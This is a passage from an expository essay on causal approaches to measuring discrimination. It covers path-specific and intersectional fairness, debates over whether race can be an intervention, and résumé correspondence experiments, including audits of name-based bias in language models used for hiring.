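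Setting a characteristic by intervention differs from comparing people who already share it, as Salimi and colleagues show with two invented colleges. In College I, both departments select on hobbies, which are correlated with gender. Department A admits 80 percent of its male applicants and 20 percent of its female applicants, and Department B does the reverse. The college admits 32 percent of men and 32 percent of women overall, because most applicants of each sex choose the department that disfavours them. If every applicant's department is set to the same one, the admission rates of men and women differ by 60 percentage points, whichever department is chosen.

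In College II, both departments select purely on qualifications, and half of the men and half of the women are qualified. Here the raw figures look bad for women:

| College II | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 100% | 80% |
| Department B | 44% | 20% |
| Whole college | 50% | 50% |

A benchmark test that adjusts for department would indicate discrimination against women in both departments, but the gaps arise from who applies to each one. Few men apply to Department A, and all of them are qualified. Most of the qualified women also apply there, so Department B gets few qualified women. Setting everyone's department breaks the link between qualifications and choice of department, and each department would then admit half of the men and half of the women.

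Justifiable fairness is easier to apply because the user only has to list the admissible characteristics, not draw a full causal diagram. Salimi and colleagues prove that a classifier is justifiably fair if it predicts its training labels well and those labels are independent of the inadmissible characteristics, given the admissible ones. Their program, Capuchin, adds and removes training records until this independence holds. On a standard dataset of US incomes, one version of Capuchin removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1 percent. These results depend heavily on the list of admissible characteristics, which the user cannot derive from any dataset.

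### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Another approach is to divide the total effect of membership into its direct and indirect parts. In the lending example, the only characteristic between membership and the decision is the credit score. Let S(a) be the score a person would have in group a, and let D(a, S(a′)) be the decision if the bank applied group a's cut-off to the score that the person would have in group a′. Group 0's advantage then has two parts:

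direct effect = P(D(0, S(1)) = 1) − P(D(1, S(1)) = 1)

indirect effect = P(D(0, S(0)) = 1) − P(D(0, S(1)) = 1).

The direct effect is the change in approvals if people kept group 1's scores but the bank applied group 0's cut-off. The indirect effect is the further change if they also got group 0's scores. The middle term is the approval rate for group 1's scores under group 0's cut-off, a combination that never occurs. Group 1's scores range from 470 to 670, and group 0's cut-off under the equal-risk rule is 600, so the middle term is 70/200, or 35 percent.

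| Rule | Group 1's scores and cut-off | Group 1's scores, group 0's cut-off | Group 0's scores and cut-off | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-risk | 10% | 35% | 50% | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Group-blind | 22.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Counterfactually fair | 30% | 15% | 30% | −15 | 15 | 0 |

The indirect effect is 15 percentage points under every rule, because members of group 1 lose 30 points on a score with a range of 200. The equal-risk rule adds a direct disadvantage of 25 percentage points, the group-blind rule adds no direct effect, and the counterfactually fair rule offsets the loss with a direct advantage for group 1.

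These figures would be the same if we evaluated the direct effect at group 0's scores instead, but only because scores are evenly spread and all the cut-offs lie within both groups' ranges. If the bank raised group 1's cut-off under the equal-risk rule from 650 to 680, which nobody in the group can reach, the total effect would be 50 points. It would split into 35 direct and 15 indirect when evaluated at group 1's scores, but 40 direct and 10 indirect at group 0's. Auditors who report a direct effect therefore have to state which group's scores they used.

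A gap in observed rates can also have a spurious part, which arises when something affects both group membership and the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the observed gap always breaks down into direct, indirect and spurious parts. In the school example, having a class with low marks raises a teacher's chance of dismissal by 8.6 points, and the spurious effect of neighbourhood is minus 8.6 points, so the observed gap is zero.

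An association that is "spurious" in this technical sense can still be harmful. Plečko and Bareinboim mention redlining, in which lenders refuse applicants from certain postcodes. Where people live may be correlated with their race because of a shared history, without either causing the other in the model. Refusing people by postcode would then harm one race more than another, even though changing an applicant's race would not change the decision. Such a lender would satisfy every criterion based on the effect of A on D but would violate the criterion of equal decision rates.

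Path-specific fairness builds on this division. When several characteristics lie between the attribute and the decision, the indirect effect splits further into separate paths, and the definition requires that no effect flow along the forbidden ones. Someone has to decide which paths are forbidden, and the law gives some guidance. Plečko and Bareinboim associate the doctrine of disparate treatment with direct effects and disparate impact with all other effects, except where business necessity justifies using a characteristic that differs between groups. At Berkeley, using an applicant's gender would clearly be forbidden, but using the choice of department might be acceptable.

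Whether a lender's rule counts as fair can depend on this choice. If the path through credit scores is acceptable, only the direct effect counts, and only the group-blind rule passes. If both paths are forbidden, the counterfactually fair rule passes when the two effects are allowed to cancel, but no rule passes when each effect must be zero.

A path may be acceptable for one attribute but not for another. Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, allow for this in a method that ranks people by their counterfactual scores. To compute what a person's score would have been with a different gender or race, they keep acceptable characteristics at their actual values and recalculate unacceptable ones. In one simulation, a moving company hires partly on weight-lifting ability, which depends on gender but not on race. If the company may consider lifting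 ability, a female applicant's counterfactual score uses her actual ability; otherwise, it uses the ability she would have had as a man.

Of the causal definitions, path-specific ones seem to me the closest to how people argue about discrimination in practice, but they are hard to apply. Salimi and colleagues object that estimating effects along particular paths requires very strong assumptions and is often impractical.

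### From the whole population to one person

Effects can also cancel in less extreme cases than the matching example. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that favours men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half of all applicants are young, so the direct effect of gender across the population is zero. About 59 percent of the women who apply are young, and being female lowers women's chance of getting the job by 3.6 points on average. Among younger applicants alone, being female lowers it by 20 points.

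Plečko and Bareinboim order such measures from broadest to narrowest: the effect in the whole population, among members of one group, in subgroups defined by characteristics such as age, and on one individual. If the effect is zero in every subgroup, it must be zero in the population, but the converse does not hold. A narrower measure can therefore detect discrimination that a broader one misses. Averaged counterfactual fairness is near the narrow end, since it requires a zero effect in every subgroup defined by group membership and the full record.

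Measuring an effect within narrower subgroups also shows who bears it. Under the group-blind rule, the 15-point effect in the lending example falls entirely on applicants with thrift between 625 and 655. The bank would approve all of these applicants if they were in group 0 and none if they were in group 1, and group membership makes no difference to anyone else. A subgroup result can help a defendant. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company's bias lowers women's chances by about 9 points on average but does not affect applicants with more than 20 years of education, so the company could truthfully deny discriminating against highly educated women.

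Age is convenient for defining subgroups because changing someone's gender would not change their age. Defining subgroups by characteristics that the protected attribute does affect is more problematic. Rahmattalabi and Xiang give the example of a firm that hires based on scores from biased interviewers. Comparing candidates with the same score hides the interviewers' bias, much as adjusting for postcode can hide a lender's bias. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias.

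One could instead select people by their actual scores and ask how changing their group would affect the decision, letting their scores change too. For example, the group-blind rule refuses all applicants who score 620. Those in group 0 would score 590 in group 1 and still be refused, while those in group 1 would score 650 in group 0 and be approved. With groups of equal size, half of these applicants would get loans if everyone belonged to group 0, and none would if everyone belonged to group 1. The effect is 50 percentage points, even though the bank treats everyone with this score identically.

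That calculation depends on the score equation. In the altered example, where membership of group 1 reverses the order of scores, an applicant in group 1 who scored 620 would have thrift of 550, and the bank would also refuse her if she were in group 0. The effect in the subgroup would be zero, although the bank's records would be the same. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, even with a complete causal diagram and no hidden confounding, observational data do not determine the effects for subgroups defined by characteristics that the attribute affects, apart from trivial cases such as a diagram with no path to the decision. Under the same assumptions, the data do determine the effects for the population, for each group and for subgroups defined by characteristics that the attribute does not affect.

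Rahmattalabi and Xiang emphasise that which characteristics are affected depends on when the imagined intervention takes place. An intervention at birth can affect almost everything about a person. If the intervention instead changes the race a loan officer first perceives, the applicant's credit score is already settled and can safely define a subgroup. A later intervention makes the groups easier to compare, but it leaves out any earlier discrimination. For example, changing perceived race at the loan officer's desk changes no one's outcome under the group-blind rule, because the 30 missing points are already in the applicant's file.

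### Intersections of protected attributes

A subgroup can also combine several protected attributes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier that approves only Black men and white women. The classifier approves half of each gender and half of each race, so an audit of either attribute alone shows no disparity in approval rates, even though every Black woman and every white man is rejected.

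This is the matching example again, with gender as the trait. Changing everyone's race would leave the approval rate at 50 percent, even though being Black raises the rate by 100 percentage points among men and lowers it by 100 among women. Averaging over men and women hides these effects, but a test that changed one person's race and kept their gender would detect them.

Even individual tests of one attribute at a time can miss some unfairness. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) points out that a system can treat people alike when they differ only in one attribute or only in another, and still be unfair to the combination. This can happen when some combinations never occur. For example, if everyone over 65 draws a pension and nobody younger does, no two records differ only in age group or only in pension status. The system then passes both tests, however badly it treats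 older pensioners.

Kearns and colleagues propose checking a large collection of subgroups at once. For each subgroup, they take the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate, multiply it by the subgroup's share of the population, and require the product to stay below a limit. Weighting by size keeps tiny subgroups from dominating the audit, but it gives them less protection. A limit of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 2 percentage points for a subgroup that makes up half the population, and up to 50 percentage points for one that makes up 2 percent.

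The collection of subgroups needs some structure. Otherwise, as Kearns and colleagues observe, one could call any imperfect classifier unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Even with structure, finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case. But the task amounts to finding a simple rule that predicts decisions from protected attributes, which ordinary machine-learning methods often do well enough in practice. Kearns and colleagues used regression to search for subgroups across 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime, and trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across those subgroups.

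Their criterion is statistical. A causal version would replace the observed rates with rates under joint interventions, such as do(race = Black, gender = female). Rahmattalabi and Xiang suggest handling intersections this way, treating each combination as one value of a single attribute. This works formally, but it leaves open whether the combination is a distinct cause or only two causes acting separately.

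The philosophers Liam Kofi Bright, Daniel Malinsky and Morgan Thompson argued in 2016 that causal models can state claims about intersecting identities clearly enough to test them. Yang and colleagues do this with an equation that has a term for each attribute and a further term for their product:

outcome = b₀ + b₁R + b₂G + b₃RG,

where R and G are 1 for membership of the disadvantaged race and gender. If b₃ is zero, the two disadvantages simply add up. If it is not, being a Black woman has an effect that one could not predict from the effects of race and gender separately. In the classifier that approves only Black men and white women, b₁ and b₂ are both plus 100 points and b₃ is minus 200.

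A non-zero b₃ does not quite establish that the intersection is a separate cause. The same equation can also be read as gender changing the effect of race, and the data cannot distinguish the two descriptions. Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of white men, 60 percent of white women, 40 percent of Black men and 20 percent of Black women. In percentage points, the gender gap of 20 and the race gap of 40 add up to the full gap of 60 between white men and Black women, so there is no interaction. In ratios, race and gender would together predict an approval rate of 30 percent for Black women, so there is one. Black women are 60 points behind white men either way. A fairness criterion only needs to determine whether a subgroup is treated unfairly, which is a separate question from whether its treatment involves an interaction.

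Audits often confuse the two. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, examine a common test for intersectional bias in language models. The test measures how far the model's treatment of each group is from its treatment of a reference group, and flags a combination of identities if it is further away than either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If these effects simply add, the model rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, a straight-line distance of 5 from the reference. The test flags this combination because 5 is more than 3 or 4, even though combining the identities has no extra effect.

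To see how often this matters, Rahul and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets with no interactions, each containing 738 pairs of identities. The common test wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset. Their own method, which compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09. When they added interactions to the data, their method found 84 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for an improved version of the common test. It did worse on answers rounded to a questionnaire scale, where it raised at least one false alarm in 20 percent of datasets instead of the intended 5 percent. The other published methods did so in at least 73 percent.

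### Small samples and many comparisons

Each added attribute multiplies the number of intersections and leaves less data for each one. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 full combinations. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) argues that one therefore cannot treat each intersection as a new protected attribute and apply the usual methods. Even a large dataset can have few records for some intersections. Of the 4,162 arrest records that Yang and colleagues took from the COMPAS data, about 6 percent, or 250, concerned white women.

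Suppose an auditor has 50 people in a subgroup and 30 percent of them were approved. The usual 95 percent margin of error is about 13 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of membership under the group-blind rule. If the auditor tests 738 subgroups at the 5 percent level, they would flag about 37 even if there were no real differences. A simple correction that keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent would widen the margin to about 26 points, so the audit would miss most moderate effects.

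Kearns and colleagues are more optimistic about sample size. They note that the number of records needed to check every combination of attributes grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, although the number of combinations grows exponentially. But this result applies to gaps weighted by subgroup size, and it does not make an approval rate estimated from 50 people more precise.

An auditor who can set the attributes can avoid part of the problem. Rahul and colleagues wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indians, assigning six attributes almost independently, and had 13 open language models answer questionnaires about them. Their method flagged 3.0 percent of the pairs on average, and gender identity and sexual orientation interacted most strongly in every model. They then changed the attributes within each description while keeping the rest the same, which removes the variation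 between fictional people. This confirmed the main result in all 13 models and revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of them that the original sample was too small to detect. These are differences in the traits that models attribute to people, and Rahul and colleagues do not treat them as estimates of harm.

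## Whether race or sex can be the object of an intervention

Every causal definition so far involves changing a person's group while holding fixed whatever the group does not affect. This is easy in the lending example, because the equations specify that membership of group 1 lowers an applicant's score by 30 points and does not affect her thrift. We have no such equations for race and sex. Some critics argue that race is not the kind of thing anyone could change. Others argue that nobody could change it without changing other things about the person, because race consists partly of a person's name, schooling and history.

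We can test these arguments on one case. Jamal, a Black applicant with a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university, sends his résumé to an employer and hears nothing. The name and university come from *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, by Milan Mossé, Kara Schechtman and colleagues. Suppose employers call back the following shares of applicants whose résumés are otherwise identical. The numbers are invented, though real experiments have also found fewer callbacks for applicants with names like Jamal.

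| Name on the résumé | Howard University | A comparable, mostly white university |
|---|---|---|
| Jamal | 6% | 8% |
| Greg | 9% | 14% |

### The manipulation objection

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, limits causes to things that could, in principle, be treatments in an experiment. On this view, a student's schooling can cause a test result, but the student's race or gender cannot.

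Holland compares three explanations of why a woman did well in an exam. "Because her teacher coached her" implies a comparison with how she would have done without coaching. "Because she is a woman" implies no such comparison, since Holland thinks that changing this attribute would produce a different unit of study. The sentence can only mean that women did better than men. "Because she studied" is a hard case because it is unclear how an experimenter could make someone study.

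Under Holland's rule, "Jamal got no callback because he is Black" means only that employers call back Black applicants less often. A researcher could change the name on the résumé, and that change counts as a treatment, but the rule does not settle whether the result would reveal anything about race.

Much depends on what it means for an intervention to be possible in principle. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but it is clear what the experiment would look like. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that what matters is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties, not whether someone of another race would still be the same person. If race cannot vary independently, we cannot distinguish race causing an outcome from race merely being evidence for it.

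An intervention can also be conceivable but irrelevant to the question being asked. Weinberger discusses an imagined experiment that alters a fetus's genes to change the child's race. A job candidate rejected last week is presumably not asking whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as someone of another race. In that life she might never have applied. Such an intervention could change Jamal's name, university and choice of career, leaving no résumé comparable to his actual one.

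### The modularity objection

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, objects to the view of race that the experiment requires, though she agrees that practical limits on manipulation are not the problem. On her account, the experiment makes sense only if an employer could see two otherwise identical people, one of whom happened to be Black, much as one might happen to have freckles.

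The technical version concerns modularity. A variable is modular if an analyst can change it without directly changing any other variable in the model, though others may still change as a result. Like the autonomy assumption described earlier, modularity lets an analyst replace one equation and keep the rest.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that social categories fail this requirement because many of their supposed effects are parts of the categories themselves. A thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later. The relation between hydrogen and oxygen atoms and the water molecule they form is different, because the atoms are parts of the molecule, and removing a hydrogen atom leaves something that is not water. Philosophers call this second kind of relation constitutive.

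Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. Suppose an intervention moved all Catholics from Sunday Mass to Saturday services at a synagogue. A model that treats being Catholic as a modular cause of going to Mass would predict that Catholicism kept its meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it would have become something else. They make a similar point about studies of Berkeley's admissions that hold the department fixed to find the direct effect of sex. The association of maths with men is part of what sex means in society, so how a committee would treat women in a world without that association may reveal little about discrimination in this one.

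Mossé and colleagues reconstruct the argument in four steps, here put in terms of an employer:

1. An employer directly discriminates against someone on grounds of race only if that person's race causes worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular.
3. Race is a social construct, partly constituted by things like names, schooling and family history, so it is not modular.
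4. Therefore, causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

It is hard to decide what to hold fixed when changing a person's race. Suppose a Black applicant named Jamal has a degree from Howard, a historically Black university. If we make him white but keep his name and degree, an employer may interpret both differently. If we change his name instead, we have already changed part of what marks him as Black.

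Kohler-Hausmann extends the point to ordinary credentials. Because of segregation and the neglect of Black schools, an employer may value the same high-school diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. A researcher could give both applicants diplomas from a mostly white school, or from an integrated one, but each choice brings its own associations. She concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present a credential. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), a review of work in philosophy and social science, also concludes that it may usually be impossible to manipulate social categories counterfactually.

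The objection seems strongest against changes to many people at once. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing what Catholicism is, and changing the name on one résumé does not change the social meaning of names. The population criterion looks more vulnerable, because belonging to a group could hardly mean what it does now if everyone belonged to it. A defender can interpret the criterion as an average over changes to one person at a time, with everyone else left as they are. This avoids changing everyone at once, but does not settle which of a person's features should change along with their group.

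### Perceived race and bundles of traits

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin amended premise 1 by proposing that the relevant cause is the decision-maker's perception of race, which can change while the applicant stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in causal inference research, and note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

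On this view, an experiment changes what the employer believes about Jamal's race. Everything that came before the employer formed that belief, including Jamal's education, stays fixed, as in the earlier loan officer example. Timing also mattered in a lawsuit that Kohler-Hausmann describes, over traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina. The government's expert analysed about 20,000 stop records, and the judge faulted him for not adjusting for factors such as how drivers responded to the police. But officers observe a driver's response only after the stop, when their perception of the driver's ethnicity may already have influenced the encounter.

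Jamal's degree complicates this approach. Changing his name to Greg may not change the employer's belief about his race, because a Howard degree also suggests that an applicant is Black. Changing both the name and the university is more likely to change that belief, but it changes his education too. Greiner and Rubin also assume that it makes no difference how a perception of race arises. In the invented data, employers call back 6 percent of Jamals from Howard and 8 percent of Jamals from the other university. If employers perceive both groups as Black, either the assumption fails or they care about some other difference between the universities.

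Weinberger adds that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal model. Race may have affected Jamal's qualifications years before he applied, and this employer's perception of his race cannot explain that effect. Mossé and colleagues think the proposal only moves the original problem, since perceptions of race are as hard to separate from perceptions of names and education as race is from names and education.

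In 2016, the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow instead described race as a "bundle of sticks", whose elements include names, neighbourhoods and dialects. On their account, premise 2 is false, because race as a whole need not be modular if a researcher can change one of its elements. For Jamal, a researcher could change only the name, which raises the callback rate by 3 percentage points, or only the degree, which raises it by 2.

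These are well-defined effects, but the proposal does not specify which changes are informative about race. Replacing Jamal with DeShawn also changes a stick, though both names suggest a Black applicant. Weinberger points out that researchers choose names for the racial information they convey, which suggests that a name is a proxy for race rather than a part of it. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the metaphor suggests each stick would have the same effects regardless of the rest of the bundle. In the invented data, the effect of the name depends on the degree, since changing Jamal to Greg adds 3 points with a Howard degree and 6 points with the other degree.

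### Signals of race

Weinberger denies premise 3. He argues that even if race is a social construct, it need not consist of the signs by which people recognise it. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. The high value of originals is a social convention, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original. But a researcher could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offered. The experiment would show how authenticity affects the price, even though only the listing would change.

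He calls this signal manipulation. The researcher sets the signal to the value it would have had if the person had belonged to the other group, whereas an ordinary intervention can set a variable to any value. For example, the researcher changes the name Jamal to Greg, or to another name that a white applicant would plausibly have, but not to DeShawn. The applicant's race and qualifications stay the same.

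An applicant's degree from Howard University is both a signal of race and a qualification. Weinberger notes an experiment that changes applicants' names would fail if employers could still infer race from the college. The researcher could change the college as well, which would raise the callback rate from 6 to 14 percent. Or the researcher could leave the degree alone and argue that an employer may fairly take it into account. Weinberger accepts that such choices rest on normative assumptions about what counts as discrimination.

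Weinberger's view implies that an employer who rejects a white man called Jamal, wrongly believing him to be Black, has not racially discriminated against him. Weinberger acknowledges that this is potentially controversial. Greiner and Rubin's approach would treat this rejection the same as the rejection of a Black applicant, because the employer perceives both men as Black.

Signal manipulation works less well when there are many signals. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People interpret a smile differently in a man and in a woman, so this reaction does not show that viewers of the real debate were free of bias.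 The academics could have had the male actor smile less, but then they would also have had to adjust every other gesture that people interpret in a gendered way. Weinberger concludes that if the list of signals has no end, the effect of gender has no clear meaning. He therefore expects causal analysis to work best for specific questions about particular decisions, and he does not claim that it can separate race from class.

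Mossé and colleagues object that his reply must treat every troublesome feature as a signal, including education, social class and relations of subordination. Race then amounts to little more than appearance and ancestry. That is a serious problem for anyone who accepts the richer account of race behind premise 3, but not for someone who already doubted it.

### Race as a higher-level variable

Mossé and colleagues keep the richer account but question the unstated assumption that race and the things that constitute it must appear together in one model. They instead use causal abstraction, which relates a detailed causal model to a simpler one.

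They illustrate it with a bird trained to peck at red objects. One model has a variable for an object's exact shade, such as crimson or cyan, and another has a variable only for its colour, red or blue. A single model with both variables would violate modularity, because nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade. Two separate models avoid this problem, and a rule called an alignment connects them by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

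The alignment is causally consistent if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening in the simpler model. In the bird's case, changing crimson to cyan must affect pecking in the same way as changing scarlet to turquoise. If it does, redness itself can accurately be called the cause.

For race, the detailed model contains features such as name, education, appearance and ancestry, and an alignment based on a theory of race maps them to a racial category. Changing Jamal's race means changing enough of these features for the alignment to assign him to another category, while holding the rest fixed.

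Mossé and colleagues suggest a simple alignment that assigns each résumé the race most common among the people who could have sent it. With this alignment, replacing Jamal with Greg may not change the applicant's race, since most Gregs with Howard degrees are probably Black. Most Jamals from the other university are probably Black too. Only changing both the name and the university would then count as changing race, and the effect would be 8 points. But the three résumés assigned to "Black" have callback rates of 6, 8 and 9 percent, so the alignment is not perfectly consistent.

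Mossé and colleagues allow consistency to be approximate, and they allow alignments to assign a résumé to several races in proportion. This makes the framework more realistic, but whoever applies it must decide which features partly constitute race, how to combine different effects into one measure, and how much inconsistency is acceptable. It is also an open empirical question whether any plausible alignment for race is consistent enough across settings.

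A researcher must also decide which groups of people to compare. Changing only the name on a résumé can replace a common kind of applicant with a rare one, or with one who does not exist. A comparison involving a rare group may still matter. For instance, an auditor might compare Black and white graduates of mostly white universities, believing they deserve the same opportunities. But finding no difference would not rule out discrimination against Black graduates of Howard.

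A researcher may hold a feature fixed without denying that it is part of the category. Suppose a man and a woman both attend job interviews in skirts and makeup. This is a poor general test of gender discrimination, because norms about dress are part of gender. But it is a sensible way to compare how employers treat men who defy those norms with how they treat women who follow them.

Mossé and colleagues show that the objection fails as a general argument against causal models, because a category and its parts can belong to different models. They do not claim to settle the questions above.

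*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes giving up modularity and using backtracking counterfactuals, which let the past differ so that it fits the imagined present. If Jamal had been white, his parents would probably have given him another name, and he might well have chosen another university. This approach preserves the links between race and personal history, but the more of Jamal's history changes, the harder it becomes to tell which difference the employer would have responded to.

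### The but-for test

US courts face the same problem of deciding what to change. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether firing a man for being gay is discrimination because of sex, which is illegal under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Court applied a but-for test, under which sex is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the words of the opinion, which Mossé and colleagues quote, the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

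The majority compared the man with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired, and concluded that sex was a but-for cause. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired, and attributed the dismissal to sexual orientation.

A person's sex, the sex they are attracted to and their sexual orientation are linked by definition, so if one changes, at least one of the others must change too. The majority held the sex of the man's partners fixed and let his orientation change, while the dissenters held his orientation fixed and let the sex of his partners change. Each side could say that it had changed only one thing, but a second had changed with it.

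In 2020, the philosopher Robin Dembroff, with Kohler-Hausmann and Elise Sugarman, used this dispute to criticise counterfactual tests. As Weinberger presents their argument, facts about the employee cannot determine which comparison is right, because that depends on whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex and on why the law protects people from sex discrimination. Weinberger agrees with them about this case, but not that counterfactual tests are unsuitable in general. Mossé and colleagues report that some critics also object to the majority's reasoning, on the grounds that it treated sex as purely biological and so made the same modularity error as the dissent.

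Mossé and colleagues show how a model could support the majority's conclusion by giving gender four values: men and women who conform to gender norms, and men and women who do not. Having a same-sex partner would count as not conforming, so firing a man for it would mean treating him worse because of his gender. The model makes this assumption explicit, but someone who shares the dissenters' view could reject that assumption.

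Title VII also has a standard other than but-for causation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that it prohibits employment practices in which sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors also motivated them.

### Discrimination as a constitutive claim

Kohler-Hausmann rejects premise 1, at least if "causes" refers to the effect of changing race and nothing else. She thinks discrimination claims rest on constitutive explanations, which identify what makes something the kind of thing it is.

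She imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement when a Royal approaches. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes on walking would miss that people are deferring to a higher rank. Weinberger replies that putting a cape on a commoner would still be a good way to find out whether people on the pavement treat Royals differently. That experiment would not explain why Royals have their rank or whether the custom is wrong.

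Under Kohler-Hausmann's approach, one would ask what Jamal's name and degree mean to employers, given the history of race in the United States, and whether it is wrong to act on that meaning. This does not require isolating race from his name and degree. She still regards experiments with matched applicants as valuable evidence, and thinks they are persuasive because people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response, whatever their race.

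Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support this view with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is not wrong in the way racial discrimination is, because earlobes do not affect anyone's social standing. Yet a but-for test would detect the effect of earlobes just as it would detect that of race.

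This shows that a causal effect is not enough for discrimination in the morally important sense. It does not refute premise 1, which is only that discrimination requires such an effect. Weinberger defends that requirement on the grounds that a claim of racial discrimination would be much weaker if the employer would have treated a white applicant the same way.

Mossé and colleagues argue that constitutive explanations can be understood causally. Their example is Oona, who is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". One can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or if the norms of childhood were different. They correspondingly distinguish attribute discrimination, which depends on how an employer would have treated Jamal if he had been white, from norm discrimination, which depends on how the employer would have treated him if being Black had been differently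 constituted, for instance without its present associations.

The two questions can have different answers, as the lending example shows. If members of group 1 had the same opportunities to build a credit record as everyone else, the applicant who scored 610 would score 640. The group-blind rule would then approve her, as it would if she belonged to group 0. The equal-risk rule would approve her as a member of group 0, where the cut-off is 600, but would still refuse her as a member of group 1 unless the bank also lowered that group's cut-off of 650.

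## Interventions that an audit can define or carry out

An auditor can learn a lot about how a decision process treats groups from four interventions that don't change anyone's group, even hypothetically. Each changes something easier to define than group membership.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays the same | Whose results the auditor averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a signal | The name or other cue that a decision-maker sees | The rest of the application | The applications in the audit |
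| Changing a model's inputs | The group label, or a list of proxies for it | The model and its other inputs | The people whose records the model scores |
| Equalising a factor | One group's distribution of, say, income or school quality | Everyone's group, and how decisions depend on the factor | Members of that group |
| Shifting an approval rate | The share of a group that the decision-maker approves | Everyone's group, and the order in which applicants rank | The people whose decision changes |

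Changing signals or inputs shows how indications of group membership affect decisions. Equalising a factor shows how much it contributes to an existing disparity, and shifting an approval rate shows how decisions affect later outcomes.

### Changing what the decision-maker sees

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers fictitious applications and assign the names at random. If N is the name and D = 1 is a callback, the effect of the name is

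P(D = 1 | do(N = white name)) − P(D = 1 | do(N = Black name)),

averaged over the applications and employers in the experiment. Because the names are random, the difference in callback rates estimates this effect directly. The effect is well defined whether or not one accepts that race itself is a cause.

In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with African-American names. Applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African-American names about 15, according to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest. The gap was similar across occupations, industries and employer sizes. Bertrand and Mullainathan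 found little evidence for the rival explanation that employers were inferring social class from the names.

Equal callback rates would have meant that these names made no difference, on average, to how these employers responded to these résumés. Opposite preferences among employers could still have cancelled out. The experiment would also have missed any penalty for something it held fixed, such as a degree from Howard University.

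Researchers now run the same experiment on language models, which employers have begun using to screen applicants. A human recruiter who received one résumé under two names would probably notice, but an auditor can give a model both versions in separate requests and see both decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way. For each of 6,006 US job postings, they created four pairs of candidates who differed only in name, making 24,024 pairs in total. They instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no.

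GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. For comparison, a 2022 field experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, none significantly favoured white names and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models after the initial learning from text reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their comparison includes only one model from before 2024.

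Having both decisions for each candidate also shows how often they differ, which the average gap does not. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The decisions therefore differed in 5.8 percent of pairs, while the average gap was 2.12 percentage points, or 510 pairs.

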